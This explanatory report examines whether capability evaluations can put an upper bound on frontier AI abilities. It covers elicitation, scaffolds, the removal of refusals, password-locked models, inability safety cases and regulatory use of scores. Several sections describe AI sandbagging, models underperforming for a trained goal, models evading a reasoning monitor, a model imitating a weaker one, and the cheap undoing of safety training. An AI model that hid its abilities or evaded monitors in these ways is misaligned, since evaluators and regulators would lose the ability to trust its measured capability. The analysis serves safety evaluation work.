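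They also estimated how well repeated attempts alone would do on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, where the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a secret string. Extrapolating from the attempts they had run, they calculated that solving 75% of the challenges at least once would take 367 attempts per challenge.

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 20% for every challenge, seven attempts would be enough to pass 75%. The much larger estimate of 367 suggests that the model solves some challenges quickly but has only a tiny chance per attempt on many others. Wallace and colleagues point out that hundreds of attempts may be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer. But someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network can't fail that often.

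A larger budget can also allow longer attempts. When Glazunov and Brand doubled the maximum from 16 steps to 32, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the uncorrected memory tests rose from 0.60 to 0.76. When they instead doubled the number of attempts from 20 to 40, the score rose to 0.68.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares budgets by taking an agent's completed run and checking how much the agent had achieved at a lower level of spending. This keeps the model, the task and the run the same. But an agent that knew it had less to spend might have worked differently, so the method may exaggerate how much less an agent achieves on a small budget.

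On Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, success rose as models spent more money and tokens, although some models benefited much more than others. On BOTS v1, where the agent acts as a defender and investigates an attack using computer logs, more spending brought no meaningful improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score there with less money and fewer tokens than some other models. An attacker with budget left can run more commands and recover from a mistake, but the defending agent often spent its extra money on more searches after missing the key piece of evidence.

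### Scaffolds and tools

A well-known comparison of two testers' results is harder to interpret than the Naptime experiment. RE-Bench is a set of research-engineering tasks from METR, an independent evaluation organisation. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the reference solution it started with, and a score of 1 means it matched an expert. Anthropic reports an average of 0.2386 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four of the tasks. Its predecessor, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 0.21.

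Critics have compared this with the 0.51 that METR had earlier measured for the older model on the same four tasks. On these figures, changing the tester made ten times as much difference as changing the model. If elicitation explains the difference between testers, Anthropic's test missed more than half of what the model could do.

But Anthropic had modified the tasks, and it warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's because of differences in infrastructure. The gap of 0.30 may reflect weaker elicitation, changes in task difficulty, different infrastructure or a mixture. Readers can't tell from the two scores alone how much each contributed. This makes the comparison weaker evidence than the Naptime results, where Glazunov and Brand reproduced the original scores before changing the set-up.

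Some scaffolds also handle part of the task themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all four of Anthropic's custom challenges involving several networked machines, and Anthropic noted that it struggled to chain steps together. Anthropic also tested the model with Incalmo, a scaffold for multistage attacks that replaces many low-level commands with a few high-level ones. Given five tries at each of three simulated networks, the model extracted all the target data from two of them. Because the two sets of tasks were different, these results don't measure how much Incalmo improved performance. Incalmo also didn't work outside those scenarios, so Anthropic treated the result as a preview of what models might do rather than a sign of immediate harm.

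A tool's value also depends on the task. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a web browser for both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, browsing was one of the two main sources of improvement. In the cyber challenges, the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time.

### Refusals

Removing refusals was the other main source of improvement in biology. On one test, which asks for long written answers about how someone might create a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored 0 because OpenAI's safety training made it always refuse, so the score gave no information about what the model knew. After training that removed the refusals and added biology practice, the model scored higher than human experts, who score about 20%.

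The safety training was also easy to undo. Wallace and colleagues made a helpful-only version of the model with a short round of reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general-ability benchmarks, such as a difficult science exam, stayed about the same. Anyone with the weights and enough expertise could do something similar.

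Removing refusals did not raise gpt-oss's cybersecurity scores, because the model had never refused the cyber tasks. OpenAI's o3 refused them only 0.7% of the time, so Wallace and colleagues didn't use a helpful-only version of o3 for those tests. Anthropic ran its cyber tests on both the public version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a helpful-only one, to make sure that safety measures weren't affecting the results.

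A helpful-only model, like any fine-tuned version, needs a commitment of its own, so a proof about the public version doesn't cover it.

### Fine-tuning

Besides removing refusals, Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in both subjects, using OpenAI's own best reinforcement learning methods. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars of computing power who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

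In biology, scores on many tests rose substantially during training, mostly because the model could browse and stopped refusing. The model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built a dataset to train that skill.

The cyber experiment has the cleaner design. The team trained the model on 264 easier capture-the-flag challenges, used Cybench to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They blocked websites that contained solutions. The score on the professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. On a set of simulated networks, which require longer attacks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

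The team also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, but this brought no improvement. None of their additional cyber methods, including having the model choose among its own proposed steps, added more than four percentage points.

They attribute this to gpt-oss's extensive earlier training as an agent. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, giving up too early or mishandling its tools, rather than from a lack of security knowledge, and more security practice didn't fix these problems. A model with less general training before the test might gain much more.

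Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the models' maximum capability. They used fairly little training data and simple scaffolds, and other researchers have got better results from scaffolds in which one agent delegates work to others. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the "High" level of capability, at which stricter safeguards apply. That conclusion is an argument for an upper bound, so it needs more evidence than one failed attempt.

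The resources put into fine-tuning are also a poor predictor of how much it will raise a score. Donoway and colleagues argue that a latent ability may take few resources to bring out. In the experiments on models with a deliberately hidden ability, a single example was sometimes enough. However, a million-dollar effort on gpt-oss gained almost nothing in cybersecurity.

### Models trained to underperform

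Nobody knows the full capability of an ordinary model, so when an elicitation method fails, testers can't tell whether the method was weak or the model lacked the ability. Researchers get around this by training models to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and researchers can compare it with the score each method reaches without the password.

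Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning in this way in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. In tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. On a multiple-choice exam, recovery took a few hundred examples. A correct choice among four options carries at most two bits of information, while a full solution shows the model much more about the kind of answer the tester wants.

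The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used solutions from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its own true level, no matter how many solutions they added. They note that this weakens an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem gets worse as models improve, because testers can't write expert demonstrations of tasks no expert can do.

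Testers who can't demonstrate a skill may still be able to recognise it, so Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in criticising code, provided the model's ordinary answers were good enough. The method did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

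An ability can also stay hidden if the fine-tuning covers the wrong tasks. Fine-tuning on one locked subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. Fine-tuning on a subject outside the training to underperform was not very effective at unlocking them. The model did badly on that subject too, although it hadn't been trained to. A developer who fine-tuned a model on ordinary office work might therefore fail to unlock a hidden cyber ability.

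*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared a wider range of methods and included models that resisted elicitation more strongly. On multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, prompts with worked examples recovered much of the hidden ability, and combining methods worked better than using one. Activation steering, in which testers alter the numbers inside the network while it runs, did not work. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning, including the kind that removes refusals, recovered the ability of the more resistant models.

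Another low-effort method is to write the beginning of the answer and let the model continue. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that this recovers part of the hidden ability without any training or examples. A test that relied on this method alone would still underestimate the model's ability.

These experiments favour fine-tuning, but they may make elicitation look too easy. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) objects that simple prompting or further training brought out the hidden abilities of earlier models of this kind, so a method that works on them may only show that the abilities were poorly hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues also worried that, because they had trained their models specifically to do well with the password, an ability that a model hides for some other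 reason might be harder to bring out with a few examples.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If the training that hides an ability also damages it, testers may wrongly blame their method for failing to recover it. The password guards against this because testers can use it at any time to check that the full performance is still available.

### Looking for a correction factor

The best-known attempt at a common measure of gains from elicitation is *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The paper reviews improvements to trained models, such as tools, prompts and scaffolds, and estimates how much more training computation would have raised the score by the same amount. If a model trained with computation C performs as well with the improvement as a model trained with C′ does without it, the compute-equivalent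 gain is C′/C.

Toolformer, for example, was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some tests it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so on those tests the fine-tuning was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training computation. Most of the improvements in the review were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a 20-fold one, while fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The AI Security Institute still cites a range of five to 20 times.

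Individual gains vary far more than that range suggests. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a model to follow instructions improves its scores on tests of following instructions as much as multiplying its training computation by more than 3,900 would, but brings no gain on many other language tests. They ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in the individual estimates. They also took their numbers from papers that introduced new techniques, and researchers seldom write such papers about techniques that fail. Converting these factors into points on a cyber test would require knowing how scores on that test rise with training computation.

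A factor for the scores themselves works no better, since multiplying the invented model's 31% by 20 would give far more than 100%. Odds, s/(1 − s), make more sense because they can grow without limit while the score s stays below 100%. The model's odds are 31 to 69. To adjust that score, the table uses the change in odds that Naptime produced with one attempt per task, treating every score as a simple success rate. For the memory tests, it uses the corrected versions, with the better error detection in both the before and after scores.

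| Model and tests in Glazunov and Brand | Before | With Naptime | Same change applied to a score of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.71 | 98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, buffer overflow | 0.01 | 0.40 | 97 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, memory corruption | 0.26 | 0.32 | 38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, memory corruption | 0.27 | 0.22 | 26 |

The scaffold and testers are the same in all four rows, and each model appears twice. The projected score still ranges from 26 to 98, with the threshold of 50 in between. Adding different models, subjects and methods could only widen the range.

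The published cases probably also overrepresent large gains, because people tend to repeat a test when they suspect the first tester did it badly. Many of the largest gains come from older models, whose first tests left out step-by-step reasoning or tools. Developers now train models to use both, so stronger elicitation has less room to raise scores on tests that include them from the start. But Cybench scores were still rising with larger budgets in 2026, so elicitation matters even with better models.

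The evidence doesn't support even a rough general correction factor. How much stronger elicitation raises a score depends on how good the fixed elicitation was, which readers of the proof can partly judge because the prompt, scaffold, tools and settings are public. The invented developer allowed one attempt per task and did no fine-tuning. Both are reasons to expect that stronger elicitation would raise the score, but only further tests on that model can show whether the gain would exceed the 19 points between 31 and the threshold.

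## What it would take to show that a model cannot do better

Suppose the invented developer runs those further tests. It gives a team a helpful-only model, better scaffolds and money for fine-tuning, and the team's best score is 40. The developer now wants to claim an upper bound, that the model's elicited capability is below 50. Safety researchers call the reasoning behind this claim an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model is safe because nobody can get it to do the harmful thing.

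*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual premises. For the invented model they are roughly these:

1. A model that scores below 50 on the cyber tasks can't carry out the real attacks people worry about.
2. The model scores below 50 even after fine-tuning on such tasks.
3. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
4. The model will stay below 50 for as long as people use it, whatever it learns and however they modify it.

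The team's result supports the second premise but not the third, and without the third the argument collapses.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that no amount of testing can fill this gap while testers judge a model only by its behaviour. One reason is that testers have no check on whether elicitation has worked. Another is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from the text it is given. A model that narrowly fails every part of an attack might learn the missing parts while attempting it. They allow one exception in principle, for human misuse, where testers only need to be better than the attackers at finding what the model can do.

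### Testers who stand in for the attackers

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* turns this exception into an argument with two premises. The first is that the testers are at least as able as the attackers they stand in for. The second is that the deployment is stationary, meaning the model and its surroundings stay as they were during the test. If both are true and the testers can't get a score above 40, the attackers probably can't either.

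In Redwood's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. There are probably fewer such terrorists than contractors, and each is probably less skilled. The team should be compared with all the attackers together, because only one of them has to get lucky. A team might have a 60% chance of finding a crucial trick and a single attacker only a 5% chance, but if 50 such attackers work separately, there is a 92% chance that at least one finds it.

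Real deployments change, for example when someone publishes a better scaffold. The testers and the terrorists can both read about it, so Redwood suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of stationary ones and repeating the test for each. This works only while the weights stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can still respond to a bad result. Once the weights are public, the testers would have to match the efforts of everyone who might ever improve the model, and Redwood doubts that a developer can do that.

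Stolen weights cause a similar problem. Testers have an advantage partly because they can use a helpful-only model and fine-tuning, but a thief could have both. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state, whose abilities are secret. The upper bound therefore applies only to a particular kind of attacker. The invented developer might be able to defend the claim that no criminal group with $10,000 will get this model to 50, but not the claim that nobody will.

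### Getting the model to do its best

Good testers can still get a bad result if the model underperforms for reasons of its own. Redwood considers two remedies.

The first is to prompt a helpful-only model. The argument for relying on this has three claims:

- The testers have listed the ways in which the model might underperform.
- Helpful-only training has removed most of them.
- The remaining ones are unlikely.

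The list can easily be incomplete. One of Redwood's less obvious entries is imitation of humans. A model asked to fool a program that detects harmful text might write what a person would write, even though it could work out something better.

Training removes an unwanted behavior if it shows up during training. Reluctance to do harm is easy to remove because developers can include some dangerous tasks in the helpful-only training. Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is harder to remove because a model could do it only on the few tests that matter most.

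To argue that sandbagging is unlikely, a developer can show that the model is bad at devising sandbagging strategies, that its scores continue the trend from earlier models, and that it doesn't fail easy questions while answering hard ones. The first argument gets weaker as models improve. The other two depend on knowing what score to expect, which may be unknown for an unusual skill. If a model sandbags on only a few tasks, its low scores may look odd, and if it does so on many, ordinary training is likely to remove the behavior.

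The second remedy is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. This relies on three claims, and Redwood has counterexamples to each.

| Claim | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| If the model would hold back on the test tasks, it also holds back on the training tasks | A developer splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, and the model holds back on only one, which lands in the test set |
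| Holding back costs the model reward during training | Human graders can't tell a mediocre answer from the best the model could give |
| Training removes whatever it penalises | The model never tries the strategy that works, so training never rewards it |

The second claim is already doubtful for some current tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents call the scoring tool about eight times as often as human experts do, so an agent fine-tuned to copy the experts might do worse.

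Redwood is more hopeful about the last row, because people can suggest a strategy to the model and check that it tries it. But training can also fail in more ordinary ways. Expert demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few of them. And if a model holds back only rarely, it loses so little reward that training may never correct it.

The experiments with password-locked models test some of these claims directly. Redwood sees two limits to these experiments, besides the worry that a model underperforming for its own reasons may work differently from a password-locked one. First, a sufficiently capable model could sandbag the experiments too. Second, researchers can only hide an ability they already know how to bring out, so the experiments can't cover one that nobody has seen.

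### Flattening curves and safety margins

A developer can argue that more elicitation would add little to the score, rather than that its elicitation was perfect. To support this, it plots the score against elicitation effort, extends the curve and adds a margin for error.

Suppose the invented model solves 31 tasks with $10 of computing per task set, 37 with $100 and 40 with $1,000. The last tenfold increase added three points, half as many as the one before. Even if the next one added six points again, the score at the $10,000 limit would be 46. With 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of almost five points, so this forecast is rough, but it's a reasonable estimate of what an attacker using the same method would score.

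An attacker can use a different setup from the one tested. On the buffer overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo with the Naptime scaffold scored far above the plateau expected from repeated attempts at the original prompt.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence. The researchers, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, gave models far more tokens than usual and let them revise and resubmit their answers. They count a curve of score against tokens as nearly flat if the score at the largest budget is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. The table shows average gains on five benchmarks. The gain from resubmitting is the difference between the score of a model's first answer and its best score over all its answers.

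| Benchmark | Usual and extended budget, in tokens | Points gained from the extended budget | Points gained from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
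| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |

HealthBench is the clearest example of a misleading plateau. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget, and using more than 600 times as many tokens raised them almost no further. Yet resubmitting raised the share of answers above a fixed quality mark by 14.2 points, with most of that gain coming within three submissions. (The two columns score HealthBench differently, so the sizes of the two gains aren't strictly comparable.) A tester who allowed only one answer could have seen the scores level off and underestimated what the models could do.

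Feedback can also change where scores level off. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4's score leveled off when the model wasn't told whether its answers were right. When it was told, its score was still rising at five million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a plateau may reflect a time limit or a cap on the number of turns.

In cybersecurity there may be no plateau to extrapolate from. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt.

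A safety margin is supposed to cover elicitation methods that testers have not tried. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, calls any single round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole purpose of such tests is to find a ceiling. A developer could get a ceiling by adding a conservative estimate of the gain from better elicitation to the measured score, and AI Lab Watch criticises OpenAI for not specifying such a margin.

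In symbols, if the best score so far is S* and the margin is m, the claim is

C(M) ≤ S* + m

With S* at 40, the developer needs a margin, m, of less than ten points to stay under the threshold. That margin holds only if no method in the elicitation class raises the score more than m points above S*. Past gains vary too much to set one margin for every model, so a defensible margin needs evidence from similar models, similar tasks and testers who had already tried hard to raise the score.

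### Failing at something easier

Sometimes testers can avoid the dangerous task altogether. If an attack can't succeed without a certain step, then

P(attack succeeds) ≤ P(step succeeds)

If a model can find a usable flaw in at most 5% of servers and gets no help finding flaws, it can break into at most 5% of them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) makes a related substitution, replacing the claim that a model is bad at finding vulnerabilities with the claim that it does no better than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of vulnerability tasks. The developer must show this and also defend the assumption that the tasks and test conditions resemble the real world.

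Google DeepMind made an argument from missing prerequisites for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these, which would be enough for the argument.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes that a saboteur needs stealth. It cites the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a 2012 software error that led the trading firm Knight Capital to send out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lose more than $460 million. Both were accidents, so they don't prove that a saboteur would have succeeded, but they show that one bad change can cause enormous damage before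 anyone stops it, even if nobody hides it for long.

An attacker may also be able to supply the missing step. A model that can't find vulnerable servers is still useful to a criminal who has bought a list of them. And the developer still needs an upper bound on the model's performance at that step. This is the original problem again, but somewhat easier, because a short task leaves less room for clever scaffolds.

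Failure at one step is the strongest evidence that a model cannot do the whole task when the step is necessary because of how the task works, nobody can supply it from outside, and the model fails it by a wide margin after serious elicitation. The order in which humans learn skills is a poor guide to which skills a model needs first. Chess programs, for example, beat grandmasters long before robots could reliably set up the pieces. Barnett and Thiergart make a similar point about forecasts. A single improvement could produce a warning sign and the dangerous ability together, so developers might not see the warning sign first in weaker models, as they hope to.

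### Proof over every input

The methods so far rely on experiments. A mathematical proof about the weights could in principle cover every possible input, whereas the cryptographic proof of a score covers only the runs that produced it. To rule out a dangerous ability this way, the developer would need an exact definition of a harmful output, a proof that no input leads to one, and a guarantee that nobody changes the weights.

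*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did something like this for very small networks. Each network has one layer, reads four numbers between 0 and 63, and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can check them all. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% over 151 trained networks.

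Gross and colleagues then looked for shorter proofs. They found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Using this, they proved an accuracy of at least 95.3% on average with about four million times less computation. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 lowered the guarantee to 70%.

These are lower bounds on accuracy, but the same method could in principle give an upper bound on harm by counting every harmless output as correct. That bound would still be an average over inputs, and an attacker chooses the input. If a proof guaranteed harmless outputs for 95% of the 16.8 million inputs, about 840,000 inputs could still produce harmful ones. Ruling out harm would require a guarantee for every input, and a language model that accepts hundred-token prompts has far too many possible inputs to check by brute force.

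Shorter proofs have a different problem, which is that errors compound. A short proof simplifies the network and has to assume that the resulting small errors combine in the worst possible way. In one experiment by Gross and colleagues, on a network with one layer, this made the bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was useless. If each layer could at worst double an error, 80 layers could multiply it by about 10²⁴.

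Later work has removed some of the obstacles. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the need to write each proof by hand as the main bottleneck, and outlines how to build one from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler features. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (2025) proves that a model's output stays the same across a set of inputs if those inputs can shift its internal numbers only slightly compared with the lead of its first choice. The proof covers every input in the set, but only when that condition holds, and a capable model's output normally changes with what people type.

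*BlockCert* (2025) applies some of these ideas to a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. It measures error on a set of test prompts and does not claim a guarantee for all inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), proof and verification methods still work only on small models.

Even a complete proof for the invented model would not cover fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the weights. The proof would also need a formal definition of a successful attack, and an attack's success depends on the server as well as on the text the model writes.

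### What the evaluator can tell apart

In October 2026 the discussion turned from the model to the person or program evaluating it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that a test's results depend on which inputs that evaluator can tell apart.

The theory describes both the evaluator and the model by which inputs they can tell apart. All inputs are divided into cells, each containing inputs that the agent can't tell apart, and an agent with finer cells is sharper. Mahran's main assumption is that an agent's reply depends only on what it perceives, so two inputs in the same cell get the same reply. The model has no memory from one question to the next, and any random seed counts as part of the input.

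In Mahran's example, each input is a worked solution to a problem. Its reasoning is either valid or flawed and its final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible inputs. The judge reads only the digit. It sends a solution to the model and accepts any reply that looks the same to it, which here means any solution with the same digit. Three models take the test:

- The first reads both the reasoning and the digit. It always returns a valid solution with the correct digit and passes all 20 times.
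- The second can read only the digit. It gives exactly the same replies and also passes all 20 times.
- The third can read only the digit and mistakes every 8 for a 3. It has to give the same reply to a solution ending in 3 and one ending in 8, so it fails one of them.

The judge has caught the third model, which misses a distinction the judge can draw. The judge can't tell the first model from the second, because the first has ignored what it knows about the reasoning. A pass therefore shows that a model can draw distinctions at least as well as its judge, but it doesn't limit how much better the model might be.

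A failure shows that a model cannot do better only if the model is cooperating. The first model could misread 8 as 3 on purpose and give exactly the same replies as the third model.

If a second judge reads the reasoning, the two judges together can tell all 20 inputs apart, and a cooperative first model can prove that it reads the reasoning. But if the first model keeps returning valid solutions instead, it fails every time the reasoning is flawed, and so does the second model, which can't do any better. The judges see identical failures and can't tell which model is hiding an ability.

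The same reasoning applies to the invented developer. A model that could score 70 might reply exactly as a model limited to 40 would, and then no one could distinguish the two by their replies, however expert the grader or difficult the tasks. An argument for an upper bound that relies only on behaviour has to assume that the model is trying. This problem differs somewhat from the familiar worry about weak prompts, because more effort spent on the model won't help if it keeps replying as a weaker one would.

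The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens in practice. It shows that a perfect imitation exists, but Mahran adds that a real model might not be able to compute it or know what a weaker model would get wrong. The theory also assumes perfectly sharp distinctions, which real networks don't have. For language models, the half about catching shortfalls is weaker than it seems, because a system that can copy its prompt can pass Mahran's test without being competent at anything. This problem doesn't affect the half about concealment.

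The theorem concerns a fixed model observed through its replies, so testers can get around it by changing the model or examining something the model doesn't control. Mahran discusses experiments in which researchers told models to underperform and then added random noise to their weights. For all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, some noise raised the score, whereas models already doing their best got worse. A rise like that is good evidence that a model was holding back, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it was cooperating, because on a difficult task the noise may destroy the ability before it destroys the habit of hiding it.

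### Do models recognise tests?

A model that can tell tests from ordinary work can hold back only on the tests. Mahran describes an experiment in which researchers told Mistral Large to do its best but left a developer's note that gave it a reason to underperform. The model did badly, but it returned to full performance when they removed a few words saying that someone was monitoring its answers. The researchers didn't establish why the model behaved this way, but it had evidently responded to a sign of being watched.

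In another experiment Mahran cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus appear to have underperformed without being told to, to pursue a goal they had acquired in training. Models were also harder to catch when they knew about the monitor and had instructions to hide what they were doing. A monitor that read their reasoning missed 16–36% of successful sandbagging attempts under those conditions, compared with 2–6% when the models didn't know about it.

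These results come from older models in artificial settings, so they show that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is now. The laboratories take it seriously enough that Google DeepMind tests for situational awareness and OpenAI's framework has a research category for sandbagging. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument note that situational awareness also makes a product more useful, so developers are working to increase an ability that the argument relies on models lacking.

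### How much evidence would be enough

A failed search can be strong evidence that a model cannot do better if people know how often that kind of search succeeds. Demanding certainty may seem unfair, since scientists don't prove absence with certainty either.

Suppose that, before the team starts work, there is a 30% chance that the invented model can reach 50. If the team would discover this ability 95% of the time when it exists, failing to find it lowers the chance to 2%. If the team would discover it only half the time, the chance is still 18%. The developer therefore needs to know the team's success rate, which a report that the team tried hard doesn't provide.

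Developers could measure how often a team misses an ability that a model has. They could hide abilities in some models by several methods, mix in models that lack those abilities, and have the team search them all without knowing which is which. They could also ask a second team to beat the first team's best score on new tasks within the same budget, and record how often the second team's score is higher by more than the claimed margin.

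Even if the second team stayed within the margin on 20 out of 20 comparable models, the margin could still be too small for as many as 14% of such models, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 models, all within the margin.

Such a record could support a useful upper bound on misuse if the developer also names the class of attackers, keeps the weights secure and sets a date for the next test. The developer should list what would overturn the argument, such as a new scaffold or a leak. The argument would not carry over easily to a model that hides its abilities for its own purposes, because the success rate was measured on abilities that people had hidden. For such a model, the developer needs evidence that the model can't influence, and current methods provide little of it.

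The acceptable chance of error depends on what happens if the argument is wrong. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument recommend matching the rigour of the evidence to how severe the harm would be, how exposed people are to it and whether anyone could control it. A 2% chance of error might be fine for a model that helps with petty fraud but not for one that could shut down hospitals.

Upper bounds will also become less useful as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that models will eventually cross the thresholds, and that developers will then have to replace inability arguments with arguments that their safeguards work.

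Developers can act before they have proof that a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's highest level of cyber capability. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. While still testing Astra, OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

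## What a regulator can conclude

OpenAI could tighten its own security based on a suspicion. But a regulator that orders a company to add safeguards may have to defend the order in court, so it needs to know exactly what its evidence supports.

If the invented model had scored 59 instead of 31, a regulator could conclude with 95% confidence that its ability meets the threshold of 50, without asking whether a better prompt exists. A lower passing score could more easily be due to luck. For example, a model with an expected score just under 50 will solve 55 or more of the 100 tasks about 18% of the time. The lowest score that rules this out at 95% confidence is 59. If the rule refers to the score itself rather than the ability behind it, a score of 50 is enough.

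A regulator can't conclude from a score of 31 that a model is below the threshold of 50 without also assuming that a model capable of 50 would probably have scored more than 31 under this elicitation. The proof can't establish that assumption.

### Above and below the threshold

How a regulator can use a score also depends on who chose the elicitation and whether the prompts are public. A developer might want to publish only a commitment to its prompts and scaffold, as it does for the weights, because a good scaffold is worth money and publishing a prompt that elicits a working attack is dangerous.

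| Proved score | Who chose the elicitation | Prompts and scaffold | What the regulator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50 | developer or regulator | disclosed | The model has crossed the threshold, and anyone can check that the prompts didn't contain the solutions |
| Above 50 | developer | only committed | The model has probably crossed it, since a developer has little reason to fake a high score |
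| Above 50 | regulator | only committed | The regulator knows that the model has crossed it, and the public has to trust the regulator about the prompts |
| Below 50 | developer | disclosed | Nothing yet, but experts can judge how strong the elicitation was and try to beat it |
| Below 50 | developer | only committed | Nothing |
| Below 50 | regulator | disclosed | The model is probably below the threshold, if the regulator's testers are good at elicitation |
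| Below 50 | regulator | only committed | The same for the regulator, while the public has to trust its testers |

A regulator that chooses the elicitation methods itself removes the developer's temptation to choose weak ones, but its testers may know the model less well than the developer's engineers do. It would do better to let those engineers try their hardest to elicit the capability first, and then add its own attempts.

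Disclosing the scaffold matters because the same model can score very differently in different scaffolds. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on 89 command-line tasks in which the same model passed from 20% to 80% of them, depending on which publicly ranked scaffold it ran in. If the threshold were 50%, the choice of scaffold alone would determine whether the model reached it.

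The researchers' own experiment shows why a regulator should also read the code behind a high score, including the scaffold (the program built around the model). With its scaffold, a very small model found all nine flaws that the researchers had planted in a piece of software. Without the hand-written parts of the scaffold, the same model found none that they could confirm by crashing the software. The high score still shows what someone can do with the model, but restricting that model would achieve little, because the result depended mostly on the hand-written parts.

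In June 2026 the US government acted on evidence of this kind. It issued an export-control directive suspending foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. As Anthropic understood it, the trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government lifted the directive on June 30, after its own researchers had tested the safeguards.

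According to Riegler and colleagues, the argument was about how much the jailbreak added to what people could already do, which nobody had an agreed way to measure. Anthropic has since drafted a scale on which a jailbreak scores zero if a publicly available tool does equally well. A proved score above a threshold also leaves open how much the model adds to what people could already do, unless whoever set the threshold took existing tools into account.

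### One score, three conclusions

Bayes' rule makes the missing premise explicit. It tells the regulator how far to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, given how likely that evidence was under each hypothesis. Call the invented model capable if its elicited capability is 50 or more, and call a score of 31 or less low. Then

P(capable | low) = P(low | capable) × P(capable) / P(low)

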